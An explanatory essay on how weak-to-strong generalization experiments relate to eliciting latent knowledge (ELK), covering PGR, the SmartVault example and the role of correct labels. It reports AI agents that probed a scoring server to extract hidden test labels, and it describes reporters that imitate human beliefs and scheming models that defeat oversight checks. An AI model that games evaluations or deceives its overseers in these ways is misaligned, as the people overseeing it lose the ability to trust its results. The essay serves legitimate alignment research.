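# How weak-to-strong experiments differ from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and which differences matter

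## The two setups side by side

Weak-to-strong generalization and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) are two research problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. Both concern models that know more than the people who train them. Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. RLHF needs raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. People can't tell whether a million lines of machine-written code are safe to run by skimming them, so their ratings would carry little information about the code's safety.

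The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on alignment theory, published ELK as a theoretical problem in December 2021. The problem is how to train a model to report what it knows about a situation when people cannot check the answer. Two years later, a team at OpenAI published an experiment in which a small language model supervises a large one. Researchers often read the results of such experiments as evidence about ELK. Whether that reading is justified depends on how the two setups work.

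### A small model supervises a large one

No broadly superhuman models existed in 2023, so nobody could directly study how people would supervise them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) instead substitutes a small model for the human and a large model for the superhuman system. The experiments start with pretrained models, which have learned to predict text from a very large collection of it, and fine-tune them, which means training them further on one task. For a language task with known answers, the procedure is as follows.

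1. Split the training data in half. Fine-tune the small model on one half, using the correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Let the weak supervisor label the other half, which it has not seen. It gets some of these items wrong. Its labels are probabilities (say, 0.8 for "yes") and not flat verdicts.
3. Fine-tune the large model on those labels, errors included. This is the strong student.
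4. Fine-tune a second copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.
5. Score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on test items, against the correct answers.

The student can end up better than its supervisor even though it is trained to match the weak labels, and a perfect match would reproduce every mistake. Burns and colleagues point out that plain fine-tuning on unlimited data should produce that perfect match. But they train on limited data for a few passes, and the large model has probably learned something very close to the task during pretraining. If so, the weak labels don't have to teach it how to judge, say, whether a sentence is grammatical. They only have to indicate that grammaticality is the property to judge, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough for that. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the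 company's plain-language account of the work, describes the aim as eliciting the strong model's "latent knowledge", a phrase that is also part of ELK's name.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 84%. Then PGR is (72 − 60) / (84 − 60) = 12/24 = 0.5, so the student has recovered half the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

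In this example, the supervisor makes 40 mistakes on 100 test items, so a student with 72 right answers must have got at least 12 of those 40 items right and can't simply have copied the supervisor. The student still gets 28 items wrong, and PGR doesn't show which ones they are or whether they have anything in common. A PGR of 1 wouldn't mean that all the answers are correct either, since the ceiling model misses 16 items. The ceiling is an estimate of what the large model can do on the task with correct labels. Burns and colleagues informally treat it as everything the strong model knows about the task.

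The experiment used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, and three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as science questions, sentiment, ethics and common sense, each converted into a choice between two classes. The chess task was to find the best first move in a puzzle. In the reward modelling task, the model had to predict which of two chatbot responses a human rater had preferred. Reward models matter a good deal here because RLHF trains chatbots against them.

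The students almost always beat their supervisors, though by very different margins. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the gap. On reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20% even when supervisor and student were close in size. In chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the difference in size was small.

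The best-known figure from the work, a median PGR of nearly 80% across the 22 language tasks, is higher than any of these. Burns and colleagues reached it with the smallest supervisor and the largest student by adding a confidence term to the training objective, which rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions even where the weak labels disagree. Without the term, the median for this pairing was about 25%, lower than the headline "about half" because the gap in size between the two models is the largest tested. The term slightly hurt the smaller students, and OpenAI said the method did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. Other remedies helped on particular tasks. Training through a chain of intermediate model sizes improved the chess results, and extra unsupervised training on the chatbot responses raised PGR on reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 points.

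These results are from 2023, on models that are now several generations old, but they are still the figures people quote. The team took the positive PGRs as a sign that the problem is tractable, and the poor results on reward modelling as evidence that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. The conference version, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, has the same headline figures but softens the claim about RLHF to "may scale poorly".

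### A vault, a camera and a model that predicts the video

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces its problem through an imaginary security system, the SmartVault. The vault holds a diamond. It has far too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate well, so the owner builds an AI system to operate them. The owner can watch the room through a camera.

The system's main component is the predictor, a model trained to forecast video. It uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next if the system carries out those actions. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome is good. A second model learns to imitate these judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video the second model would rate as good. The design is attractive because nobody needs to understand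 the actions themselves.

The weak point is that the person sees only the video. Some sequences of actions may produce a video of the diamond sitting safely on its pedestal when a thief has swapped it for a fake or something has interfered with the camera, and the person would approve them. The search procedure has no reason to avoid such plans, and may well favour them if deceiving a camera is easier than stopping a competent burglar.

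Yet the system contains the information that would expose the plan. The predictor correctly forecast that the camera would keep showing a diamond after a complicated series of events, which it could hardly have done unless its internal computation somehow reflected the tampering. ELK is the problem of extracting this latent state, meaning the facts that the predictor represents but the video may not show.

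"Latent" here means hidden from the person who asks. Knowledge can be hidden even when the human and the AI have the same evidence, because the AI may be able to infer more from it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams the same camera and laser-scanner data to its own control system and to a human. The human can't interpret the laser scans, so the shapes and distances of nearby objects are hidden from the human, while the AI may estimate them well. Adding more cameras to the vault would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

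The obvious remedy is to question the predictor, so Christiano and colleagues add a second output, the reporter, that answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter shares the part of the network that works out what is going on. It is hard to train because, in the cases that matter most, people would often give the wrong answer themselves and so cannot supply reliable labels. The baseline strategy avoids those cases in training. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens and any tampering is clumsy and obvious. The reporter is trained on human answers about these easy scenarios, in the hope that it will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI does things that people can't follow.

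### Two reporters with the same training record

The hope has some basis, because the predictor already understands the room, and the most natural way to answer a question about the room might be to translate that understanding into words. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that does this the direct translator.

To show what can go wrong, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes for simplicity that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each depends probabilistically on some of the others. The two nets need not contain the same variables. The human's might have one for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator searches those points for the diamond, checks which of the human's categories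 its position falls under, and answers accordingly.

Another reporter, the human simulator, would also do well in training. It takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from seeing them. It never uses the predictor's variables for the diamond.

The direct translator and the human simulator both say that the diamond is there if it is safe and the video shows it, and both say that it is gone if a clumsy thief carries it off in full view. If a skilled thief replaces it with a perfect fake, the direct translator says that it is gone, but the human simulator says that it is there, because a person watching the video would believe that. Only the skilled theft distinguishes the two reporters, and the training data cannot include it, since no human labeller would have known the right answer. The reporters therefore give identical answers on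 the whole training set and have identical loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce), so nothing in the data favours the direct translator, which is the honest one.

Mistakes in the human labels make the problem harder, because a direct translator loses points whenever a labeller is wrong, while a human simulator reproduces the error and scores perfectly. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume labels without errors, since the problem remains even then.

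Better data does not obviously fix the baseline either. One proposal is to have a human operate the vault and try to fool human observers, then use the operator's own account as the label. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that the observer doesn't check. A reporter that imitates the observer would then answer incorrectly, as intended. But a reporter that imitates a person who checks all hundred would answer correctly, and it would still fail on an attack that relies on physics no human knows. The ELK report covers several other repairs, including AI assistants that improve the labellers' understanding and penalties on reporters that are complex or slow. For each, it describes a situation in which training could still favour a bad reporter.

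### What connects them, and the standard each sets

Burns and colleagues describe their setting as "a general methodology for empirically studying problems like ELK and honesty". They also name the human simulator as a failure to look for. Its counterpart in the experiment is a student that reports what it predicts the weak supervisor would say instead of giving its own best answer.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" looked in two ways for signs that the student was imitating the supervisor's errors. One was to count how often the two agreed on test items. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means the student was picking up some of the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students reproduced fewer mistakes than smaller ones. That is encouraging, though it may only show that a small language model's errors are hard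 for a large one to learn.

In the other check, they appended the supervisor's verdict to every question, in a sentence of the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so that the strong model could simply copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 and, with the confidence term, from about 0.8 to 0.046. So the gains in the main experiment depended heavily on the supervisor being hard to imitate. This bears directly on ELK, where the worry is about a model that can predict human judgements very well.

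The two setups differ more in their standards of success than in their failures. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that yields an honest reporter no matter what the predictor has learned or how it computes. They search for one with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that strategy would produce a bad reporter. One plausible counterexample defeats the strategy, regardless of how likely that world is. The counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The finished system should also need about as much computation as an ordinary predictor and predict about as well.

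The conditions on the breaker make the problem narrower than it may sound. Cotra explained in the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report that the thief's technology may be beyond human comprehension, as long as people can understand the outcome (the diamond is no longer in the room). Disputed or borderline cases don't count against a strategy.

Christiano and colleagues insisted on the worst case because a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might work well up to about human level and then fail quickly, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also thought that a worst-case method, if one is possible, might be easier to design than one that works in practice, because researchers can move quickly through simplified examples without waiting for experimental results. They were not confident that such a method exists, and Christiano put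 the chance at perhaps 50%.

The most recent theoretical result makes that aim look harder, at least for one large family of methods. Friedl and colleagues formalize ELK and prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. Much as in the vault example, when the evaluator is always right in training, an agent that answers honestly and an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would mark as true earn the same reward, so a strategy based only on performance cannot distinguish them. The theorem does not estimate how often training would go wrong, and it does not cover methods that use information about how an agent arrives at its answers. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded, less formally, that information beyond behaviour seemed necessary.

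Weak-to-strong results, by contrast, summarize typical performance. Accuracy is an average over test items, and the headline PGRs for language tasks are medians or typical values across datasets. A median can be near 80% even if the confidence term had no effect or made results worse on some datasets, as Burns and colleagues report it did. A SmartVault reporter that answered correctly about 99 videos in 100 and failed only on the one with undetectable tampering would have 99% accuracy but be useless for its intended purpose.

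The worst case in ELK also ranges over all the ways a predictor might come to represent the world, not just over test items, while any single experiment samples only the few models trained for it. A high PGR therefore can't show that a method meets ARC's standard. Nor is a counterexample on paper evidence that typical models will behave badly, since the breaker never has to argue that the bad world is probable. Much of the interest in comparing the two setups is in what evidence the experiments can provide about how training *usually* turns out.

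For that question, the details of the setups matter more than the standard of success. The table compares the main weak-to-strong experiment on language tasks with ELK under its baseline training strategy.

| Part | Weak-to-strong experiment | ELK |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A small model's predictions, including its mistakes, on items it did not train on | Human answers, only for situations that people fully understand |
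| Test items | Held-out items from the same dataset as the training items, with known correct answers | Situations in which people cannot tell what happened, such as tampering that leaves no trace on video |
| Answer format | One of two classes | An answer in ordinary language to a question in ordinary language |
| Subject of the questions | Public benchmark material, such as science questions or the sentiment of a post | The latent state of one particular situation, such as whether the diamond is in the room |
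| Network that answers | The large model itself, fine-tuned on the task with a new output layer | A reporter attached to a predictor, which must go on predicting as well as before |

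## When a difference between experiment and target undermines a conclusion

An experiment can differ from its target in many ways and still be informative. A difference listed in that table undermines a conclusion only if the experiment's result depends on it. In an appendix on research method, Burns and colleagues call a setup analogous if its results do not rely on assumptions that will break down in the future, which makes them likely to be "qualitatively similar" to future results. They had superhuman models in mind. For ELK, the test is whether a result relies on something that holds in the experiment but fails in the vault.

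Because the definition is about results, the same setup can be analogous for one conclusion but not for another. The definition also requires only qualitative similarity, so even a setup that fully met it would give no reason to expect the same PGR in the target.

### Four conclusions that need different support

People draw at least four kinds of conclusion from weak-to-strong results:

- A student can exceed its supervisor.
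- One training method beats another.
- A method recovers a given share of the gap, such as half or 80%.
- A method is safe to rely on where nobody can check the answers.

The claim that a student can exceed its supervisor needs the least support, since one clear case establishes it. In 2024 the interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, repeated the experiment with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising a Llama model of 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement (on four others every model was nearly perfect). But we can learn little about ELK from this claim alone, since Christiano and colleagues never denied that a reporter might turn out honest.

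An unrealistic experiment can still show which of two methods is better if the unrealistic feature helps or hurts both about equally. Often it doesn't, because different methods rely on different things. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic search for better weak-to-strong methods on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for the best of four existing methods that two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning. The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on other datasets. The best one worked on both mathematics and code. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before any training, and those were much worse for code. In a trial on Anthropic's production systems, a method that had scored 0.78 on the original data gained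 half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's preferences too crudely in that trial, so the result may not reflect a basic limit. These tests changed the dataset and scale within one kind of experiment, and ELK differs from the original experiment more than they did.

Rankings of methods can also depend on model size. In EleutherAI's replication, the confidence term beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on a t-test). This is consistent with the original experiments, in which the term also had little effect at comparable model sizes.

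The share of the gap recovered (PGR) is even more fragile, because it depends on which mistakes the supervisor makes as well as how many. Burns and colleagues tested this by starting from the correct answers and flipping just enough of them to match the error rate of a real weak model. In different versions, they flipped answers at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, on those where the ceiling model was least sure, or on those where it was most confidently right. PGR varied widely across these versions, even though the labels were equally accurate.

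If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, about 70% of the questions whose right answer is "yes" are still labeled "yes", so the prediction that best fits the labels is the correct one. With enough data, a student can recover the truth from them. If the same number of errors all fall on the longest questions, the best-fitting rule gives the right answer on shorter questions and the wrong one on the longest, and a student that learns this rule repeats every mistake. An experimenter could therefore get a high PGR just by making the errors random. Burns and colleagues warn that random errors would be very unlike those of human supervisors.

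The conclusion that a method is safe to rely on needs the most support. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), Jan Leike, who worked on the OpenAI experiment, describes using a weak-to-strong method on tasks without known answers as partly a "leap of faith on generalization". He adds that superhuman models would probably understand when their developers were taking that leap. He also notes that his team had not studied how a reward model trained this way holds up when another model optimizes against it. This matters because benchmark items come from a fixed dataset, while an optimizer searches for outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, much as the vault's search procedure may favour plans that fool the camera.

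Average scores are even weaker evidence about a model that is scheming, meaning it deliberately tries to defeat its developers' checks. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Ansh Radhakrishnan proposes evaluating methods against held-out correct answers only if models are assumed not to be scheming. To prepare for scheming models, a red team would build models that try to undermine the method. He found it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong techniques work on scheming models, though he did not think this was fatal to the approach.

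### What the student learns, and what the experimenter can see

A difference between experiment and target can change what the student learns, or it can change only what the experimenter can find out about the student. The difference affects learning if repeating the training run without the differing feature would produce a different network.

The supervisor's labels affect what the student learns, since a human's labels would give it different corrections at every step. The correct answers to the test items don't affect the student if the experimenter uses them only to score it after training. Without them, the student would make the same mistakes, but nobody could calculate its accuracy. If the experimenter also uses the answers to decide when to stop training or which of several methods to keep, they help determine which student the experiment produces.

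If a difference affects only measurement, the experiment can still be good evidence about what training produces. If student models usually learn the intended task from a certain kind of label, they still do so when nobody has the correct answers to check them against. But the lack of correct answers is a serious problem for someone who has to decide whether to trust a particular model. EleutherAI's team concluded that even when a model generalizes as hoped, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than unaided human supervision.

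A method can also raise PGR without eliciting what the strong model knows, because PGR counts correct answers however the student reached them. Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most common answer to a problem in the mathematics dataset was often the right one. In the code dataset, the agents grouped solutions by which AI model had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Both tricks raise the score without using the weak labels or the strong model's knowledge. The researchers therefore ran the main search on chat preferences, which were harder to game.

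It also matters whether a difference makes the experiment easier or harder than the target. If the experiment is easier, a failure is a bad sign for the target, but a success may not carry over. If it is harder, a success carries over, but a failure may mean little.

Burns and colleagues think that two of the main differences make their experiment too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, whereas nobody trained the strong students to predict what small models say. Much of the benchmark material was also probably in current models' pretraining data. Both differences weaken the encouraging results on language tasks. They don't weaken the discouraging result on reward modelling in the same way, because a method that works poorly under favourable conditions should work even less well under worse ones. This assumes that the cause of the poor result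 is also present in the target. Burns and colleagues list the contrast between reward modelling and the language tasks as an open question, so the cause could be something peculiar to the ChatGPT data.

The size of the gap between supervisor and student may instead make the experiment's results too pessimistic. Leike's rough guess is that the superhuman models his team hoped to align would be less than four orders of magnitude beyond human level in effective pretraining compute, while the experiment spanned about seven. The near-zero PGR in chess with the smallest supervisors may therefore come from a wider gap than developers would first have to cross. This is somewhat reassuring for a plan that proceeds in modest steps, but less so for ELK, which sets no limit on how far the predictor's understanding may exceed a person's.

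### Writing the weak label into the prompt

The experiment that appended the supervisor's verdict to every question is the clearest example of a single difference upsetting several conclusions. The tasks, the supervisor's verdicts and the scoring stayed the same, and only the ease of imitation changed. Side by side, the average PGRs were:

| Training method | Original prompt | Weak label in the prompt |
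|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence term | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The ranking of methods became less clear, and the share of the gap recovered fell. The confidence term's lead shrank from about 0.6 to 0.044, and the uncertainty in its new average is more than twice the average itself. Burns and colleagues report that the term still improved on plain training and achieved non-trivial generalization in several tasks, so the ranking did not reverse. But the right-hand column alone would have given little reason to recommend the term.

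The modified prompt is an extreme case because the student only had to read one word. A human simulator in the vault would have to work out what a person would believe after watching the video, which may be easy for a very capable predictor but still takes some work. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if imitation were possible but harder.

The test was also harsher than ELK's baseline strategy in one respect. The weak labels contained errors, so a student that copied those errors fitted the training data better than one that answered correctly. In the ELK baseline, where the human labels are correct, training neither favours nor penalizes honesty.

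A second experiment suggests that the collapse was not just an artifact of the wording. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a model's internal activations for a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could represent the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The student hardly improved on the supervisor. When they instead trained the student on correct answers, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, it was substantially more accurate than its labels. The most informative version combined the two by adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student ended up close to that supervisor's accuracy before the noise was added, so it had removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

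Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews one framework in which the student improves on its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes, and other results in which the gain grows with the mismatch between the two models. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) derives that the student's performance approaches the supervisor's unless some constraint on the optimization prevents it. If students improve mainly because something keeps them from fitting their supervisors' mistakes, their gains are weak evidence about a predictor that can model people well. The students did beat their supervisors, but whatever kept them from fitting the mistakes may be absent in the vault scenario.

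### A model of the problem, or a family of methods

Which differences count as faults also depends on the purpose of weak-to-strong work, which researchers disagree about. The original paper describes it in two ways. The main text presents the weak and strong models as an analogy for people supervising superhuman systems, and an appendix lists "weak-to-strong generalization techniques" alongside RLHF as something developers could use to align such a system.

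On the first reading, the experiment is a testbed for any proposed method. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) calls it an "empirical verification framework for superalignment techniques". On the second reading, weak-to-strong generalization is itself one of the methods. Radhakrishnan contrasts it with scalable oversight, which tries to make the supervisor stronger, for instance by having AI systems criticize each other's answers. Weak-to-strong techniques instead leave the supervisor weak and try to make the student generalize well from flawed labels. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also lists weak-to-strong generalization among techniques for overseeing stronger systems with weaker ones. Leike proposes using it to train reward models on human judgements, or using a reward model trained this way to check one trained by other means.

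In a testbed, the small model stands in for a person, so it is a flaw if the model's mistakes are easier or harder to imitate than a person's. If developers apply the method to human labels, they no longer use the small model, and the worry is that nobody has tried the method on those labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) mentions the possibility of aligning GPT-5 with only GPT-4-level supervision. A smaller model would then be the actual supervisor, so it would not matter if its mistakes differed from a person's.

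Correct answers also play different roles in experiments and in practice. A testbed needs them for scoring, and under the rules Radhakrishnan describes, only the stand-in for the human may train on correct labels for the task. A developer using a method in practice has no reason to follow that rule and should use any reliable labels available. But there may be none for the questions that matter most, and trusting the method on those questions would still take Leike's leap of faith, even if it scored well elsewhere.

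Weak-to-strong results are evidence about ELK only to the extent that the experiment reproduces what makes ELK hard. A method can do well in the experiment by assuming that the hard part is already solved. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes training the strong model on its own predictions where it knows the answer, and on weak labels elsewhere. This is a sensible way to avoid bad labels if the model's predictions are its honest best answers. In ELK's vault example, however, the reporter's predictions may be those of a human simulator, and training on them would reinforce the wrong reporter.

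## Where correct labels enter the experiment

Weak-to-strong experiments study training without reliable labels, yet they use correct labels at several points. Some of these uses shape the student, and others only tell the experimenter how well it did. The language experiments of Burns and colleagues have five:

| Use of correct labels | Purpose | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Training the weak supervisor | Gives a supervisor that is competent but flawed | Shapes it, through the weak labels |
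| Balancing the two classes in each dataset | Makes random guessing worth exactly 50% | Shapes it, because the training items are balanced too |
| Training the strong ceiling | Gives the upper end of the gap in PGR | None |
| Scoring on test items | Gives the accuracies in PGR | None |
| Comparing methods and settings during development | Shows what works | Decides which student the experimenter keeps |

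Training a ceiling model does not affect the student, regardless of how well the ceiling measures what the model knows.

The weak supervisor learns from half of the original dataset, which includes correct answers to hard items as well as easy ones. No human overseer could have this training. Questions that share a premise stay in the same half, so the supervisor doesn't label items nearly identical to those it trained on. It mostly makes mistakes that a small model still makes after seeing many correct answers. A person watching the vault has never seen a labelled example of undetectable tampering, and may therefore be wrong about every such case in the same way. Students most easily copy mistakes that follow a simple rule.

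Balancing the classes looks like housekeeping, but it takes an answer key. Where one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, the team dropped items from it at random until the classes were equal. The confidence term then relies on this. For each item, the student trains towards the target

(1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict,

where the verdict is 1 if the student's probability for "yes" exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.75, a weak label of 0.3 and a verdict of 1, the target is 0.825, so the student mostly keeps its own opinion. The threshold is set so that exactly half the items in each batch come out as "yes", which makes sense only if about half of them really are. Burns and colleagues report that this balancing made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few. For unbalanced data they recommend estimating the proportions from the weak supervisor's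 predictions. In the vault, that estimate would leave out all the thefts that people can't detect.

### What counts as a correct answer

In the 22 language datasets, the correct answer is the label that came with the dataset. Some labels state facts, such as the answer to a science question, but others, such as whether an excuse is valid or a statement about fairness is reasonable, can only rest on somebody's judgement.

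In the chess puzzles, the correct answer is the first move of the solution. This standard depends least on human judgment, because which move is best doesn't depend on whether a human can see why, and a chess program can confirm it.

In reward modelling, the correct answer is the response that a human rater preferred, even if the rater fell for a persuasive but false response. A student could therefore reach a PGR of 1 by predicting human raters well, which is close to what a human simulator does, so even a high PGR on this task would not have been evidence that the student was honest. The task can still test whether a student can outperform a small model that supervises it, because the rater's preferences serve as the ground truth and the small model stands in for the fallible human.

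None of these standards is available for the questions that matter most in ELK. If a theft leaves no trace, no annotator or program can supply the correct answer, and the people whose opinions are available have been fooled. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives this lack of ground truth as the reason overseeing smarter systems is hard, and contrasts it with cases where a human can read a transcript and judge it. ELK does have correct labels for easy scenarios, but both the direct translator and the human simulator fit them.

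### Stopping at the right moment

Early stopping shows most clearly how much correct labels help an experimenter choose which version of a student to keep. When the supervisor is much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rises and then falls well before the end of its first pass through the training data. The student seems to learn the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later. An experimenter who checks the student against correct labels during training can keep the version with the highest accuracy.

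On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that using correct labels to choose when to stop training raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. This was about 10 points better than stopping when the student agreed best with weak labels on a separate set of items, so stopping by weak labels gained about 5 points. On reward modelling, stopping by correct labels gained about 5 points over training to the end.

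The two students in such a comparison come from the same training run and differ only in when the experimenter stopped it. Choosing the better stopping point requires knowledge that a developer facing ELK would lack. Burns and colleagues call stopping based on correct labels "cheating" and say that it isn't a valid method. Their main language results use weak labels to decide when to stop, and their chess and reward modelling runs don't stop early.

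Extra unsupervised training on chatbot responses, combined with using correct labels to decide when to stop training, brought PGR on reward modelling to roughly 30–40%. That is competitive with the results on the other tasks, but it is easy to misquote because a developer could copy only the unsupervised training.

The confidence term reduces the need for the answer key. Where the gap between the models was large, stopping by correct labels beat stopping by weak labels by about 15 points under plain training, but by only about 5 with the term. So a method that uses no correct answers during training can do part of the work that they would otherwise do. (Some of the measured advantage may also be luck, since a footnote warns that the best accuracy found along a noisy curve slightly overstates the true one.)

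A developer training a vault reporter would have only human labels for deciding when to stop training. If those labels contain mistakes, the reporter's agreement with them can keep rising while the reporter becomes less honest.

### Choosing among methods

Researchers also choose between whole methods, over months rather than within a single run. Burns and colleagues write that they scored students against correct answers many times while developing their method. An appendix lists about ten other ideas they tried, including other confidence terms, several ways of restraining the weights, and averaging the weights over training. Most gave little or no improvement.

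Trying many methods inflates the best score, even when all the methods are equally good. Suppose a team tries 20 methods, and each produces a student with a true accuracy of 72%. The supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 84%, so every method has a true PGR of 0.5. The team scores each student on 1,000 test items.

- Chance gives each measured accuracy a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points.
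- PGR divides by the gap of 24 points, so its standard error is about 0.06. (This ignores errors in measuring the supervisor and the ceiling.)
- The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the mean.

The team can therefore expect its best method to score about 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.06, or 0.61. If it reports only that method, it will claim an improvement that doesn't exist. With a gap of 10 points and the same error in accuracy, the best method would score about 0.77. The inflation would be smaller if all the students were tested on the same items, because their measured accuracies would tend to be too high or too low together.

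Fresh test items remove this error, because the winner falls back to about 0.5 on them. Burns and colleagues got this protection by keeping GPT-4, their largest model, out of development, and according to a footnote they also held out about half of the language tasks. They report in an appendix that they tuned settings on 8 of the 22 datasets, which would leave 14 untouched. The language results with GPT-4 as the student are therefore unlikely to be mainly a product of tuning.

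Testing on new items doesn't remove the other effect of choosing, which appears when the candidates really differ. Suppose one training method produces a direct translator in 5 runs out of 20 and a human simulator in the other 15. A researcher who knows the answers about undetectable thefts can find one of the five direct translators, and it will still do well on new test items. A developer without those answers has a one in four chance of picking a direct translator.

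Runs of the same procedure can differ by this much in other settings too. *ResearchGym* (2026) tests AI agents on real research problems. On one task, the best of three runs scored 80.4, while the average was 30.75 with a spread of 37.39. These agents were not weak-to-strong students, but their scores show how far a "best of three" result can be from the result of a single run.

In the original experiment, the most important choice of this kind is which remedy to use for each type of task. The chain of intermediate models that helped in chess, for example, gave only small improvements on language tasks in early trials and none on reward modelling. A developer with a fourth type of task and no correct answers would have to guess which remedy to use, and the held-out language datasets can't show how often that guess would be right.

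### Correct labels inside the training

Some later methods use correct labels in the student's own training. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the strong model's own answers on questions that model can answer correctly, and it identifies those questions in four steps.

1. Ask the strong model questions from another dataset whose answers are known. The main experiments use the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions.
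2. Compare the model's answers with the correct ones, and mark each question as one that the model knows or doesn't know.
3. Train the strong model, with an extra output, to predict these marks. This classifier estimates the probability that the model knows the answer to a given question.
4. On the target task, keep the model's own answer as the training label if the estimate is above 0.8. Otherwise use the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

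Apart from training the weak supervisor, no correct answers from the target task go into training. The experimenters tested the method on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and common-sense reading questions (CosmosQA). With a supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion, PGR in percent was:

| Training of the student | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
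| Weak labels only | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Adjusted weak labels, no classifier | 63.1 | 30.6 | 21.1 |
| Weak labels, classifier trained alongside but not used to choose labels | 64.4 | 33.1 | 29.7 |
| Full method | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

In the third row, the classifier had no influence on which labels the student saw. The student only learned a second task, with marks based on correct answers to other questions, and its PGR still rose by between 8 and 20 points. So some of the apparent improvement in using weak labels may come from additional training on correct ones. But adjusting the weak labels achieved nearly as much on SciQ and BoolQ without extra correct answers, so this training doesn't explain all of the improvement. On CosmosQA, the adjustment alone did nothing, and the gain came only with the classifier. Small differences in the table deserve caution, because the gap on SciQ was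 only 9.6 points of accuracy, so a one-point change in accuracy moves PGR by about ten points.

Using correct labels this way is reasonable, because real developers have many questions with known answers. A classifier trained on those questions helps with ELK only if it also works on questions developers can't check. The experiment measured how well the classifier ranked questions the model could answer above questions it couldn't, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. After training on the science questions alone, the classifier scored 89 on SciQ and about 80 on CosmosQA, but only 64 on a harder common-sense test and 48 on grade-school mathematics. A classifier trained on the mathematics itself reached 69, so that task was hard but partly learnable. The paper describes these results as "a degree of generalization", which is fair for the reading tasks but not for mathematics,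 where the score was no better than chance.

These tests also cannot show whether the classifier learned "my answer is true" or "a person would accept my answer", since either would produce the same score on questions that people can check.

### Agents that search against the score

Wen and colleagues set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong methods, and choosing by PGR became the whole research process. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers removed all training and test labels from the agents' working environments. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR, with no limit on the number of submissions.

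A score that depends on labels gives information about them. An agent can change its prediction on only one item and resubmit. If PGR rises, the new answer is correct, and if it falls, the old one was. The agents discovered this and used it on the five items they were least sure about.

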